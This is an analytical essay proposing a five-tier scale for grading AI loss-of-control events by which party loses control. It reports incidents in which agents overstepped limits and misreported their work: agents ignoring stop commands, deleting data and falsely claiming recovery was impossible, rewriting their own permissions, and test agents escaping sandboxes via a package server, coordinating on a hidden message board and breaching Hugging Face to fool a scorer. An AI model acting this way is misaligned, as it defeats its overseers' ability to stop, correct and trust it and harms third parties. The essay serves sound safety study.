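# Grading AI loss of control by whose control is lost

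## The five-tier scale and what it assumes

In AI safety, loss of control means that someone can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system in time to matter. The term doesn't specify who. For example, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself, such as writing code or sending email) may keep running after its user tells it to stop, while the company that provides it can still switch it off. In that case, the user has lost control but the company has not.

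One proposal is to grade AI loss-of-control events by who loses control. On this scale, severity rises from a single user to the organisation that deploys the system, the company that developed it, a government, and finally humanity as a whole. No published framework appears to use exactly these five tiers, although several contain parts of them. Others use different criteria. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses severity and persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt.

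### Who holds control, and by what means

The user is the person who gives the system its task. Users control the system mostly through commands, such as changing an instruction, telling it to stop, or closing the session. This control is quick because the user is often watching, but it works only as long as the software acts on the command.

The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own product or operations, such as a bank with an AI help desk. It exercises control through permissions, deciding which files, accounts and payment methods the system can reach and which actions need a person's approval. It can also revoke these permissions. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) would expect a company that runs coding agents in-house to have people review the agents' code before accepting it and approve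 any command outside a pre-cleared list. They would also expect automated monitors to flag odd behaviour and at least some agents to work inside a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment.

The company that Carlucci and colleagues have in mind is also the developer, so their list includes the model's weights, the numbers that make it up. Whoever holds the weights can retrain the model, withdraw it or shut down the servers that run it. But once a copy runs on someone else's hardware, the developer can neither correct it nor turn it off. This is why the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice for companies that build the most advanced models, is detailed about protecting weights. Signatories undertake to keep a register of every device that stores unreleased weights, encrypt them in storage and transport, set up alerts for copying to unmanaged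 devices and limit who may enter the data centre.

A government can exercise control through law and force. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission's powers to demand information, demand access to a model or recall it start on 2 August 2026. A state can also seize servers on its territory or cut their electricity. Humanity has no comparable institution or tools. Its control is the joint ability of governments, companies and the public to change course, as they did when they banned the chemicals that were thinning the ozone layer.

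| Tier | Party that loses control | What that party can normally do | Who can still step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User | Change the task, give a stop command, end the session | Deployer, developer, governments |
| 2 | Deployer | Narrow permissions, require approval, revoke accounts, take the product offline | Developer, governments |
| 3 | Developer | Retrain or withdraw the model, cut off access, shut down servers | Governments |
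| 4 | Government | Demand information, order a recall, seize hardware, cut power | Other governments, acting jointly |
| 5 | Humanity | Agree on a change of course and carry it out | Nobody |

The table lacks a row for the companies that rent out computing power. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, interviewed 14 specialists in security, intelligence and AI safety about how outsiders might detect an AI system that has escaped control. The most reliable detection point they identified was traffic to the few cloud providers through which the reasoning of the most capable agents has to pass. Those providers are not the organisations that now watch for AI safety risks. A cloud provider might well be able to cut off an agent that its user, deployer and developer had all lost control of, but the scale has nowhere to record that remaining control.

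Oversight is the ability to see and judge a system's behaviour. Control requires oversight and also the power to act on it. Bollinger and colleagues found that as agents prove useful, their operators review the output less critically, lose track of what the agents have done and hand over decisions they never meant to hand over. These operators can still stop the agents, but it is doubtful that they still have control, because nobody is watching closely enough to know when to stop them.

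### Whose control the existing definitions count

Published definitions of AI loss of control disagree about who loses it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, applies the term to scenarios in which AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control" and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The European Commission's chapter refers more broadly to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a paper from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, defines the term by whether the human operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse unwanted outcomes. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) define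 it by whether developers can no longer reliably predict or steer the system's behaviour.

These differences affect whether an ordinary event counts as a loss of control. Suppose an office worker's agent keeps sending invoices after the worker tells it to stop, and the firm's IT department cuts off its account 15 minutes later. Under the wording of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the agent never escaped control, because the IT department had control throughout. Under the think tank's wording, the answer depends on whether "the operator" is the worker or the firm. Under Uuk and colleagues' definition, the incident counts only if the developer had lost its ability to predict or steer the agent, and the developer may never hear of the incident. The European wording is the hardest to apply, because the incident counts if "humans" means some humans but not if it means all of them.

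Much of the disagreement comes from differences in purpose. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a paper on emergency response, uses the "anyone's control" definition because it confines the subject to catastrophic and existential cases, which call for a different kind of urgency. That is sensible for emergency planners, but of little use for comparing small incidents with large ones, because the definition counts nothing below the top of the scale as loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has a similar threshold, "no clear path to regaining control", and refers to "human control" without specifying which humans.

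Carlucci and colleagues come closest to what a graded scale needs. They say the people in charge of AI systems inside a company have lost control when they can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the systems' changes in time to prevent serious harm. Because the definition includes timing, an IT department that revokes an agent's account after the last invoice has gone out has stopped the agent but failed to control the invoices. They also distinguish the company's losses from society's. If someone steals a model, the company loses intellectual property, while society may face the uncontrolled spread of a dangerous technology. They argue that merging the two levels would blur the boundary of the system under study.

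The term "misaligned" has the same ambiguity. An AI system is misaligned if it tends to behave in ways that conflict with somebody's intentions, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists developers, users, specific communities and society as a whole as candidates, depending on the context. Misalignment makes loss of control more likely but is not the same thing. Uuk and colleagues point out that a system that robustly pursues its developer's aims will stay controllable, but that safety measures may also keep control over a system that does not. The five-tier scale grades only control, so a badly misaligned agent in a secure sandbox scores nothing on it.

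### Control over an AI system and control over one's own affairs

All of these definitions concern control over an AI system. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) object that the literature rarely explains what control is before discussing its loss, and they start from the person or group rather than from the AI system. They define control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them. The goals must be plausibly attainable, which rules out travelling faster than light, and they must not be certain to happen anyway, as the sunrise is. Reaching a goal by luck, as a lottery winner does, does not count as control.

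Chin and colleagues name four conditions for control. The party must be able to set goals and to change them when circumstances change. It needs a working control loop to sense what is happening, decide what to do and intervene. A heating system with a broken thermostat fails this condition because it can't sense the temperature. The party also needs enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, which they call requisite variety, after the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. A heating system fails this condition if its boiler is too small for a severe blizzard, even if its control loop works. Finally, the goals of the parts must fit the goals of the whole.

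The conditions are useful for the five tiers because they show that parties can lose control in quite different ways. A user whose stop command has no effect can see the problem but cannot intervene. A deployer with ten thousand agents and three people to check them can intervene in any one case but lacks the capacity to handle them all. Both cases belong on the scale, but a remedy for one would not help the other.

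Chin and colleagues conclude from this account that control is always relative to at least two things: who has it and at what level. In their example of a delivery company, a driver who skids off the road has lost control of the truck, but the company can send a replacement and still deliver the parcels. A driver who steals the truck has excellent control over it, but the company has lost control of the delivery. Saying only that "control was lost" in either case leaves out who lost it and at what level.

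Control can also be present for one goal and absent for another. A company may fully control an AI system and still lose control of its own business, a distinction that discussions of AI often miss. People can therefore lose control even when no AI system gains any. Chin and colleagues cite Klarna, a payments company whose AI assistant reportedly handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month, taking under two minutes each where human staff had taken eleven. Service then got worse, especially in unusual cases, and the chief executive conceded that the cost-cutting had gone too far and promised to hire people again. Klarna could have switched the assistant off at any time during that period. A court that receives a flood of AI-generated fake evidence may also lose control over its own workload, although it never had any control over the systems that produced the evidence.

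The *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses loss of control over AI systems in one section and human autonomy in another. The section on autonomy covers how reliance on AI weakens people's own abilities. In one clinical study it cites, doctors' ability to detect tumours unaided was about 6% lower after several months of working with AI, even though they could turn the tool off whenever they liked.

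The five-tier scale covers only control over the AI system, so neither Klarna nor the doctors would register on it. This is a limitation, but a scale that covered every party's goals would count almost any disappointment with technology as a loss of control. The restriction works well for users, deployers, developers and governments. It works less well for humanity, which has no stop command to give and whose control over AI is hard to distinguish from control over its own future.

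### The case for the order

The first of two arguments for ranking the parties from user up to humanity is that each party can step in when those below it fail. When a user's command fails, the deployer can withdraw permissions; when the deployer's measures fail, the developer can shut down the model; and a government can compel a developer that is unable or unwilling to act. Each further loss of control leaves fewer chances to intervene. Chin and colleagues' account of the *Titanic* similarly ties the severity of each loss to the safeguards that remain. The ship would have stayed afloat with four flooded compartments but sank with five, and even then enough lifeboats and a prompt evacuation would probably have saved the passengers.

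Safety engineering offers some support for this picture. *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies a method from safety-critical industries that treats an organisation as a control structure with controllers at several levels. Each controller issues actions to the process beneath it and receives feedback on the result, and accidents happen when the structure no longer keeps the process within safe limits. This supports the general idea of stacked controllers, but it doesn't show that user, deployer, developer and government form such a stack. The paper also works through only a simple control structure and leaves aside systems in which no single controller exists.

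The other argument is that more people depend on the parties higher on the scale. A user's agent mostly affects the user and a few others, a developer's model may run in thousands of products, and a government is responsible for a whole population. Carlucci and colleagues also call society a higher-level stakeholder than the developer, and they treat loss of life or loss of human control over critical infrastructure as losses to society.

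Both arguments have gaps. The number of people who depend on a party does not always rise with its tier. The operator of a national electricity grid is a deployer, yet far more people rely on it than on a small developer. The tier also doesn't measure how much damage has occurred. Chin and colleagues stress that losing control need not cause harm, and a loss at a low level can kill a bystander, as when a skidding truck hits a pedestrian. The scale is therefore better understood as a measure of how few backstops remain than as a measure of harm. Even then, a backstop may exist but come too late, because a user can type "stop" in a second while a recall order takes much longer.

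The middle three tiers of the scale need the most justification. Chin and colleagues distinguish only three levels: individuals, coordinated groups and humanity. Each is part of the next, so it is natural to think of a loss spreading outwards. Deployers, developers and governments all fall under coordinated groups, with no ranking among them. The five-tier scale splits that level into three ranked tiers. But a developer is usually a deployer's supplier, not a larger group that contains it, and either can lose control without the other doing so.

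### What a single number requires

A grade from 0 to 5 compresses five separate facts into one number. This loses no information if the facts form a Guttman scale, which the social scientist Louis Guttman described in the 1940s. The items on a Guttman scale have a fixed order of difficulty, and anyone who passes a hard item also passes all the easier ones. Suppose a test with one addition, one multiplication and one long division forms such a scale. A teacher who sees a score of 2 then knows that the pupil solved the addition and the multiplication and failed the division.

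For AI, the items are the five parties, in the order user, deployer, developer, government, humanity. Each is scored 1 if it has lost control and 0 if it has kept it, which gives 2^5 = 32 possible patterns. Only six are cumulative, meaning that every party below the highest one affected has also lost control: 00000, 10000, 11000, 11100, 11110 and 11111. If all 32 patterns were equally likely, fewer than one event in five would fit the scale.

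The office with the runaway invoices could produce a pattern that fits the scale. Suppose cutting off the account fails because the agent's current session stays valid until it expires, and the developer then ends the session from its own servers. The user and the deployer have lost control, but the developer, the government and humanity have kept it, so the pattern is 11000 and the grade is 2. A reader who knows that the pattern is cumulative can tell from the grade exactly who lost control.

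Suppose a rival firm steals a model's weights and installs the model for its own staff. The staff can stop it whenever they like, and the rival firm, now the deployer, can restrict it. The developer can do nothing about that copy, but the government can still send the police to seize the servers. The pattern is 00100, much like that of the delivery company and its thieving driver.

| Event | User | Deployer | Developer | Government | Humanity | Cumulative? |
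|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway invoices | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Stolen model | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | No |

No single number suits the stolen model. Grading by the highest party to have lost control gives 3, which wrongly suggests that the user and the deployer have lost it too. Counting the parties that have lost control gives 1, the same grade as when a user can't get a chatbot to stop talking. Using the closest cumulative pattern gives 0, because changing one mark turns 00100 into 00000. The three methods agree on all six cumulative patterns. On the other 26, the highest party always gives a larger number than the count.

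Grading by the highest party that has lost control is the most natural choice, but higher grades lose more information. A grade of 3 covers four patterns, since the user and the deployer may each have lost or kept control. A grade of 5 covers sixteen, from a world in which nobody can stop any AI system to one in which individuals, companies and governments each control their own systems but humanity as a whole cannot change course. Those two situations would need very different responses.

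Many events also lack one of the parties. Someone who subscribes to a developer's own chatbot has no separate deployer, because the developer fills both roles. The simplest rule is to mark an organisation once, at the highest role it fills, and put a dash in the empty place. An event in which the subscriber cannot stop the chatbot then gets 1–000. A zero in place of the dash would instead mean that the party was present and kept control, so a backstop held. The dash also suits a party that had no control to lose, such as a government with no legal or physical reach over a model hosted abroad. The drawback is that an event with no government backstop can get the same grade as an event with a strong one.

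Dashes make the test easier to pass. With n parties present, there are 2^n possible patterns, of which n + 1 are cumulative: 5 of 16 for four parties, 4 of 8 for three, and 3 of 4 for two. An incident with only one party fits whatever happens. Incidents with few parties are therefore weak evidence for the order, even when they fit it.

Accounts of an incident often omit whether some party could have intervened, so missing information needs its own mark, such as a question mark. If the user lost control and the developer kept it, the pattern is cumulative whether or not the deployer lost it too. But if the deployer lost control and the user's position is unknown, whether the pattern is cumulative depends on whether the user also lost control.

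A cumulative pattern also doesn't show by itself that an event climbed the tiers, because it records which parties had lost control by some point but not the order in which they lost it. Five parties can lose control one after another in 120 different orders. All of them end in 11111, but only one runs from the user up to humanity. To show a climb, an investigator also needs to know when each party lost control.

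Real data seldom fit a Guttman scale perfectly, so researchers allow some misfits. They count the marks that would have to change to make every pattern cumulative, divide by the total number of marks and subtract the result from 1. By convention, a score of at least 0.9 is acceptable. Ten events with five parties each give 50 marks, so a scale with five wrong marks would still pass. AI incidents might reach 0.9 too easily. Carlucci and colleagues put the historical rate of catastrophic loss of control at zero, so the humanity column contains only zeros, which can never produce a misfit at the top of the scale. Past events can therefore test the order of the lower tiers, but only argument supports putting humanity at the top.

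## Agents that disobeyed a user or a deploying company

Most known incidents on the two lowest tiers involve agents that write software or manage accounts. These agents can delete a file or send a message without waiting for a person's approval, so when they ignore an instruction, the effects are immediate. Three incidents have enough published detail to establish who lost control, although Amazon disputes the press account of one.

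### A database deleted during a code freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building a web app with an AI coding agent from Replit, a software development platform. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* reports that he had worked with the agent for nine days and that the app, its database and the agent all ran on Replit. Lemkin had told the agent to freeze the code and, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), not to change any code without permission, but it deleted the live database.

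The database held records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies, according to Dhaka Stream. Lemkin discovered the deletion only when he returned to the project, so nobody interrupted it. By his account in SFist (2025), the agent then produced false reports, fake user data, and a message that recovery was impossible.

That message was wrong. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback feature that returns a project, including its database, to an earlier checkpoint. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the company had backups, and Replit recovered the data.

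Lemkin lost control as the user, because his freeze had no effect and he learned of the deletion too late to stop it. He still had a way to undo the damage but seems to have believed the agent's message. An agent's false report can therefore keep a user from trying a remedy that works.

It is less clear whether Replit, the deployer, also lost control. Masad called the deletion "unacceptable" and wrote that it should never be possible, conceding that the product had failed to keep the agent away from live data. But Replit could still shut the agent down, and it reversed the deletion. Carlucci and colleagues count the ability to reverse a system's changes in time as part of control, so Replit seems to have kept control. The company that trained the underlying model could have cut off Replit's access, but that would not have restored the deleted records.

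### An inbox emptied despite stop commands

Summer Yue is director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, where her job is to make AI systems behave as people intend. In February 2026 she connected OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on her own Mac mini, to her main email inbox. According to TechBriefly (2026), she asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had worked well for weeks on a less important test inbox, but it deleted more than 200 emails from the main one.

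Yue said the agent lost her instruction during context compaction, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026). A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so agent software condenses the older parts of a long session into a summary. If the summary omits an instruction, the model no longer has it. A larger inbox reaches that limit sooner, which would explain why weeks of testing had not exposed the problem.

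Compaction doesn't explain why the agent kept going when Yue sent it several new commands to stop. She couldn't halt it from her phone. In a post that Fortune (2026) quoted, she wrote that she had to run to the Mac mini "like I was defusing a bomb", and she ended the program there.

It is unclear how many emails she permanently lost. The AI Incident Database records only that the agent attempted to delete emails. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), a study of incidents reported on the social network X, describes hundreds of emails as deleted or archived, and archived emails are easy to restore.

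Few others could have intervened. Peter Steinberger, who developed OpenClaw, had no way to shut off a copy running on somebody else's computer. Yue's email provider could have revoked the agent's access to her account, and if the agent was using a model in the cloud, the model's developer could have blocked its requests. But neither company was likely to notice within minutes. The five-tier scale also leaves out the email provider and Steinberger, who wrote the agent software but did not train the model it ran on.

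### An Amazon outage with a disputed cause

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, let the company's Kiro coding agent change a live system. The agent deleted the environment to rebuild it, and a system that customers use was down for 13 hours, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. The Financial Times relied on four unnamed people. One of them, quoted in TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, said that the engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention" and that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable".

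Amazon replied that the cause was user error, not AI. It said someone had misconfigured a role (the set of permissions that determines what a person or program may do), and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The interruption was brief and affected only AWS Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 geographic regions. No customers enquired about it. Amazon also called the newspaper's claim of a second outage entirely false.

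The misconfigured role explains why Kiro could delete the environment, but not why it chose deletion as the fix. An ordinary script with the same permissions would have deleted the environment only if someone had written that command. Still, permissions are the deployer's main means of control, and Amazon responded by making peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which suggests that permissions were the weak point.

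Kiro is a weaker case than the other two because the dispute is about what the agent had permission to do, not about whether it ignored an order. The scale of the event is also easy to overstate. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list it as a 13-hour outage of AWS infrastructure, but Amazon says that computing, storage and databases kept working throughout.

### Whether user and deployer are separate tiers

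Each of the three incidents gets a 1 for every party that lost control, but the marks, and therefore the grade, depend on how the incident is interpreted.

| Incident | Reading | Pattern | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Replit kept control because it could restore the data | 10000 | 1 |
| Replit | Replit lost control because nobody there stopped the deletion | 11000 | 2 |
| OpenClaw | Yue gets a single mark, at her highest role | –1000 | 2 |
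| OpenClaw | Yue gets one mark for her commands and another for her computer | 10000 | 1 |
| Kiro | Amazon could have restricted the agent but set its permissions wrongly | 00000 | 0 |
| Kiro | Neither the engineers nor Amazon could stop the deletion in time | 11000 | 2 |

All six patterns are cumulative. That is only weak support for the order, because no reading has anyone above the second tier losing control.

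Yue's case is the best test of whether the two tiers are distinct, because she was both user and deployer. Each organisation is marked once, at its highest role, so her case gets a grade of 2, which implies that she had lost a deployer's means of control. She had not, because she could still shut the agent down after her commands failed.

The two tiers therefore make more sense as two means of control than as two parties. The user tier covers commands, and the deployer tier covers permissions and the off switch. One person can have both means of control and lose only one, so someone in Yue's position should get a separate grade for each.

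The means can also fail in the opposite order. Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe an agent running on Google's Gemini model that edited a settings file to give itself permission to write to a code repository it was only supposed to read. In another case, an operator revoked an agent's access to the chat service Discord, and the agent took over another agent's account to keep posting. Both agents got around permissions, and neither description mentions an ignored stop command. If the person in charge could still have ended the session by telling the agent to stop, the pattern is 01000, which is not cumulative. These cases come from posts on X, so they aren't conclusive, but they show that an agent can get around a deployer's restrictions without first defying its user.

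Ranking the two tiers by seriousness is harder to defend. In another case from the same study, a user asked Antigravity, Google's coding agent, to clear a cache. Without asking for confirmation, the agent deleted everything on the user's D: drive, including years of photographs and client work. If only the user lost control, that event gets a 1, while a brief interruption to Amazon's cost-tracking service could get a 2. Counting the parties who could still step in, rather than measuring harm, doesn't help much here, because Google could still withdraw the agent but doing so would not restore the photographs.

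Sometimes an agent harms someone who is on none of the tiers. In the study's highest-scoring case, an agent submitted a code change to matplotlib, a charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. When the maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected the change, the agent published a blog post accusing him of gatekeeping and prejudice. The agent's owner later released its instructions, which were not written to provoke such an attack.

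The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) describes a smaller example. An OpenClaw agent got its user a place in a morning gym class by removing another member from the waiting list, which the user had not asked it to do. An apology didn't restore the other member's place. Neither Shambaugh nor the gym member controlled the agent that affected them, so both are third parties, and the scale would grade these events by the position of the agents' owners.

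### When an agent follows someone else's orders

An AI system that refuses a user's request may still be under control, because it may be following an instruction from someone with more authority. The leading developers publish rules on whose instructions take priority.

OpenAI ranks instructions in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. In the versions from late 2025, root rules rank highest. They come from OpenAI, and nobody else can override them. Below them are system rules, also from OpenAI, then instructions from companies that build products on its models, then instructions from users, and finally defaults that give way to any of these. The Model Spec calls the companies "developers", but on the five-tier scale they are deployers.

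In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution that sets out how its Claude models should act and why. It has a similar order, in which Claude should trust Anthropic most, then "operators" (its word for deployers), and then users, though the ranking is not strict. Claude should follow an operator's reasonable instructions even when the operator gives no reason, much as a new employee would follow a manager's.

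In one of the constitution's examples, an airline tells its customer-service system not to discuss the weather, presumably to avoid seeming to predict delays. A customer who asks about a storm gets no answer and can't change this, but the airline can by deleting one line of its instructions. The airline controls the system, and the customer never had control over that topic, so the pattern is 00000.

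Under Anthropic's constitution, a deploying company (an "operator") may restrict what Claude does for users but may not turn Claude against them. Whatever the operator says, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, so they can look elsewhere, and should not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks.

Suppose a shop instructs its purchasing agent to keep buying after the customer says stop, and the agent complies. The customer has lost control and the shop has kept it, so the pattern is 10000, the same as for Lemkin and Replit. But the shop ordered its agent's behaviour, whereas Replit never wanted its agent to delete the database. A better-behaved model might have helped Lemkin, but the shop's customer needs a refund and perhaps a regulator's intervention. Graders should therefore also record whether a party higher up ordered the behaviour.

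These rules partly support the scale, since they also put the developer above the deployer and the deployer above the user. But they rank authority rather than the seriousness of losing control, and neither document gives governments or humanity as a whole a separate level. They also describe only how a model should behave. Yue was entitled to require her approval for each deletion, but the rules could not make the model follow that instruction after the software had removed it from the text the model could see.

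### What the Loss of Control Observatory counts

The best-known attempt to count how often agents disobey comes from the Loss of Control Observatory. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, runs it with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute. The observatory logged more than 300 reports in July 2026, almost double the number in June, and its total for the year passed 1,600 by late August, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026). Most of the incidents caused no significant harm.

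To collect these reports, the prototype built by Shaffer Shane and colleagues searches X for posts that mention AI, contain a word suggesting deception or alarm, and include either an image or a link to a shared chat. A cheap language model discards clearly irrelevant posts. A stronger one, Claude Opus 4.6 in the published study, then reads the rest, including any screenshots, and scores the evidence from 0 to 9. Posts that score at least 5 count as credible, and a final step merges posts about the same event.

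From 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026, the search found 3,391,950 posts. The first model kept 183,420 of them, 895 scored 5 or more, and merging duplicates left 698 incidents. Of these, 516 scored exactly 5, the minimum to qualify. The researchers tested the scoring on 52 posts that two experts had also scored. Agreement was 0.70 between the experts and 0.77 between Claude Opus 4.6 and the experts' consensus, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The scoring is therefore about as consistent as human judgement, but it doesn't establish whether a convincing screenshot is genuine.

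A count of reports is not a rate of occurrence. The number of reports in a month, R, is roughly

R = N × p × s × d

where N is the number of sessions in which people use AI systems, p is the share of sessions in which the behaviour occurs, s is the share of those occurrences that someone posts on X with a screenshot or link, and d is the share of such posts that the software catches. The rate of occurrence is p, but the Observatory measures only R.

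Suppose, hypothetically, that the behaviour occurs in 1 in 1,000 of 10 million sessions, users post 5% of the occurrences, and the software catches 60% of the posts. The Observatory would then log 300 reports. It would also log 300 if the behaviour were ten times as common, occurring in 1 in 100 sessions, but users posted only 0.5% of the occurrences.

Changes over time raise the same problem. Monthly incidents in the published study rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9. Posts that passed the first screening rose by a factor of only 1.7, and posts with a negative reaction to AI by 1.3. This suggests that more talk about AI doesn't fully explain the rise. But several new agents, including OpenClaw, came out during those months, and nobody outside the AI companies knows how many sessions people ran. If use of agents grew fivefold, the rate of incidents per session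 may not have changed. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that wider use or changes in reporting could explain the increase.

The study's last month, from 9 February to 12 March 2026, had 319 incidents, so it is doubtful that July's "more than 300" was a record. June was probably a quiet month. If July's count was almost double June's, June had somewhere above 150 reports, compared with an average of more than 200 a month (1,600 in under eight months). Part of July's increase may therefore be a return to normal.

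Not every report describes a loss of control in the sense used here. The published study looked for scheming (the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what people intended) and behaviour that resembles it. In one entry, an AI system invented performance figures for a trading strategy it had never tested. This was deceptive, but the user could have closed the session at any moment, so it would score 0 on the five-tier scale. The study also excludes experiments, so it would not normally count breakouts during testing, such as the OpenAI agents' intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026.

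Other databases give very different totals. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database, which covers all kinds of AI harm and draws heavily on news stories, added only 148 incidents from May to July 2026. One was the incident involving Yue's inbox, added on 18 June, almost four months after it happened. The Observatory is faster and picks up incidents too minor for the news, but it relies on posts on X, whose users lean towards technology professionals, and confidentiality often keeps employees from sharing what an agent did at work. Its reports are therefore likely to over-represent individual users who lost control and under-represent companies that did.

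## The OpenAI agents' intrusion at Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on its own servers got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack another company. The agents had no outside user or deployer who could lose control first, so the case starts at the third tier, with the developer.

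Two detailed accounts came out on 26 August 2026. One is a technical report by OpenAI, and the other is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

### The test

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. Each task requires an agent to exploit a specified software flaw and retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI uses the results to decide what safeguards a model needs before release, so it had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking. It relied on sandboxes without direct internet access to contain the agents.

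The sandboxes shared one opening, an internal server from which agents could install software. The server ran Artifactory, a program made by JFrog, and could reach the internet to fetch packages. Agents that were supposed to work in isolation all used this server.

According to Wijk and colleagues, about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public, though its safeguards were reduced for these agents.

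Persistence was a problem because some of the tasks appear to be impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 make up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. An agent with an impossible task and a large computing budget could spend days looking for a way to cheat.

### Warnings before July

The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

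| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left a first note for other agents on the package server | |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the server | Around this time, an OpenAI team saw forbidden internet access |
| 26 June | Gained administrator rights on the server | |
| 27 June | Scanned OpenAI's research network | On-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required |
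| 4–6 July | Overloaded the server | OpenAI discovered the takeover and rebuilt the server |
| 7–8 July | Got back onto the internet and set up a new message board | OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut the agents out |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion |
| 19 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI computing cluster | OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert |
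| 20 July | | The two companies connected their investigations |
| 21 July | | OpenAI disclosed its role |

An agent in a training run left the first note on the server, asking other agents to upload a file it needed that was missing from its task. Other agents found such notes and began to write their own. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw an agent using this improvised message board in late May, as well as cases of forbidden internet access.

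OpenAI had a better chance to intervene on 27 June, when a monitoring tool flagged a scan of its research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff still advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. The agents' activity continued and overloaded the server a week later.

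On 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the server. The responders took it offline that day, then blocked the flaw and rebuilt the server, which erased the message board. OpenAI says the leaders in charge of the response did not know about the message board or understand the significance of the agents' communication. The company's on-call staff had identified the board eight days earlier. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, and by the end of 8 July the agents had both internet access and a new message board.

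### The intrusion

Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had found the new board. By the end of 13 July, according to Wijk and colleagues, roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never used the board. About 700 of the agents that used it took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that the models had been trying to get the test's solutions from Hugging Face's database. Wijk and colleagues found instead that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the automated scorer worked, so that they could make a fake solution look genuine. The agents had worked out within hours how to calculate the flag for any task, but some had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained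 the flag. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. The next day, agents uploaded malicious datasets that made Hugging Face's servers first reveal secrets and then run commands. The agents went from running code on one machine to having administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of linked servers) in less than 13 hours.

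By OpenAI's count, the agents ran code on 41 of the servers that provide Hugging Face's live service. They also downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts and internal messaging. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform.

The agents increasingly worked for one another. One issued about 10% of all the assignments on the message board while it was active, and some ran experiments to help the others even though doing so was likely to ruin their own task. Another agent noted that its instructions did not cover attacking Hugging Face and paused, but went ahead after a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few refused, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical" in its recorded reasoning. By then, an agent's behaviour depended at least as much on the board as on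 the task OpenAI had given it.

The attack had largely died down before Hugging Face ended it. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same time. Wijk and colleagues think an external process killed them but don't know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

### Who alerted whom

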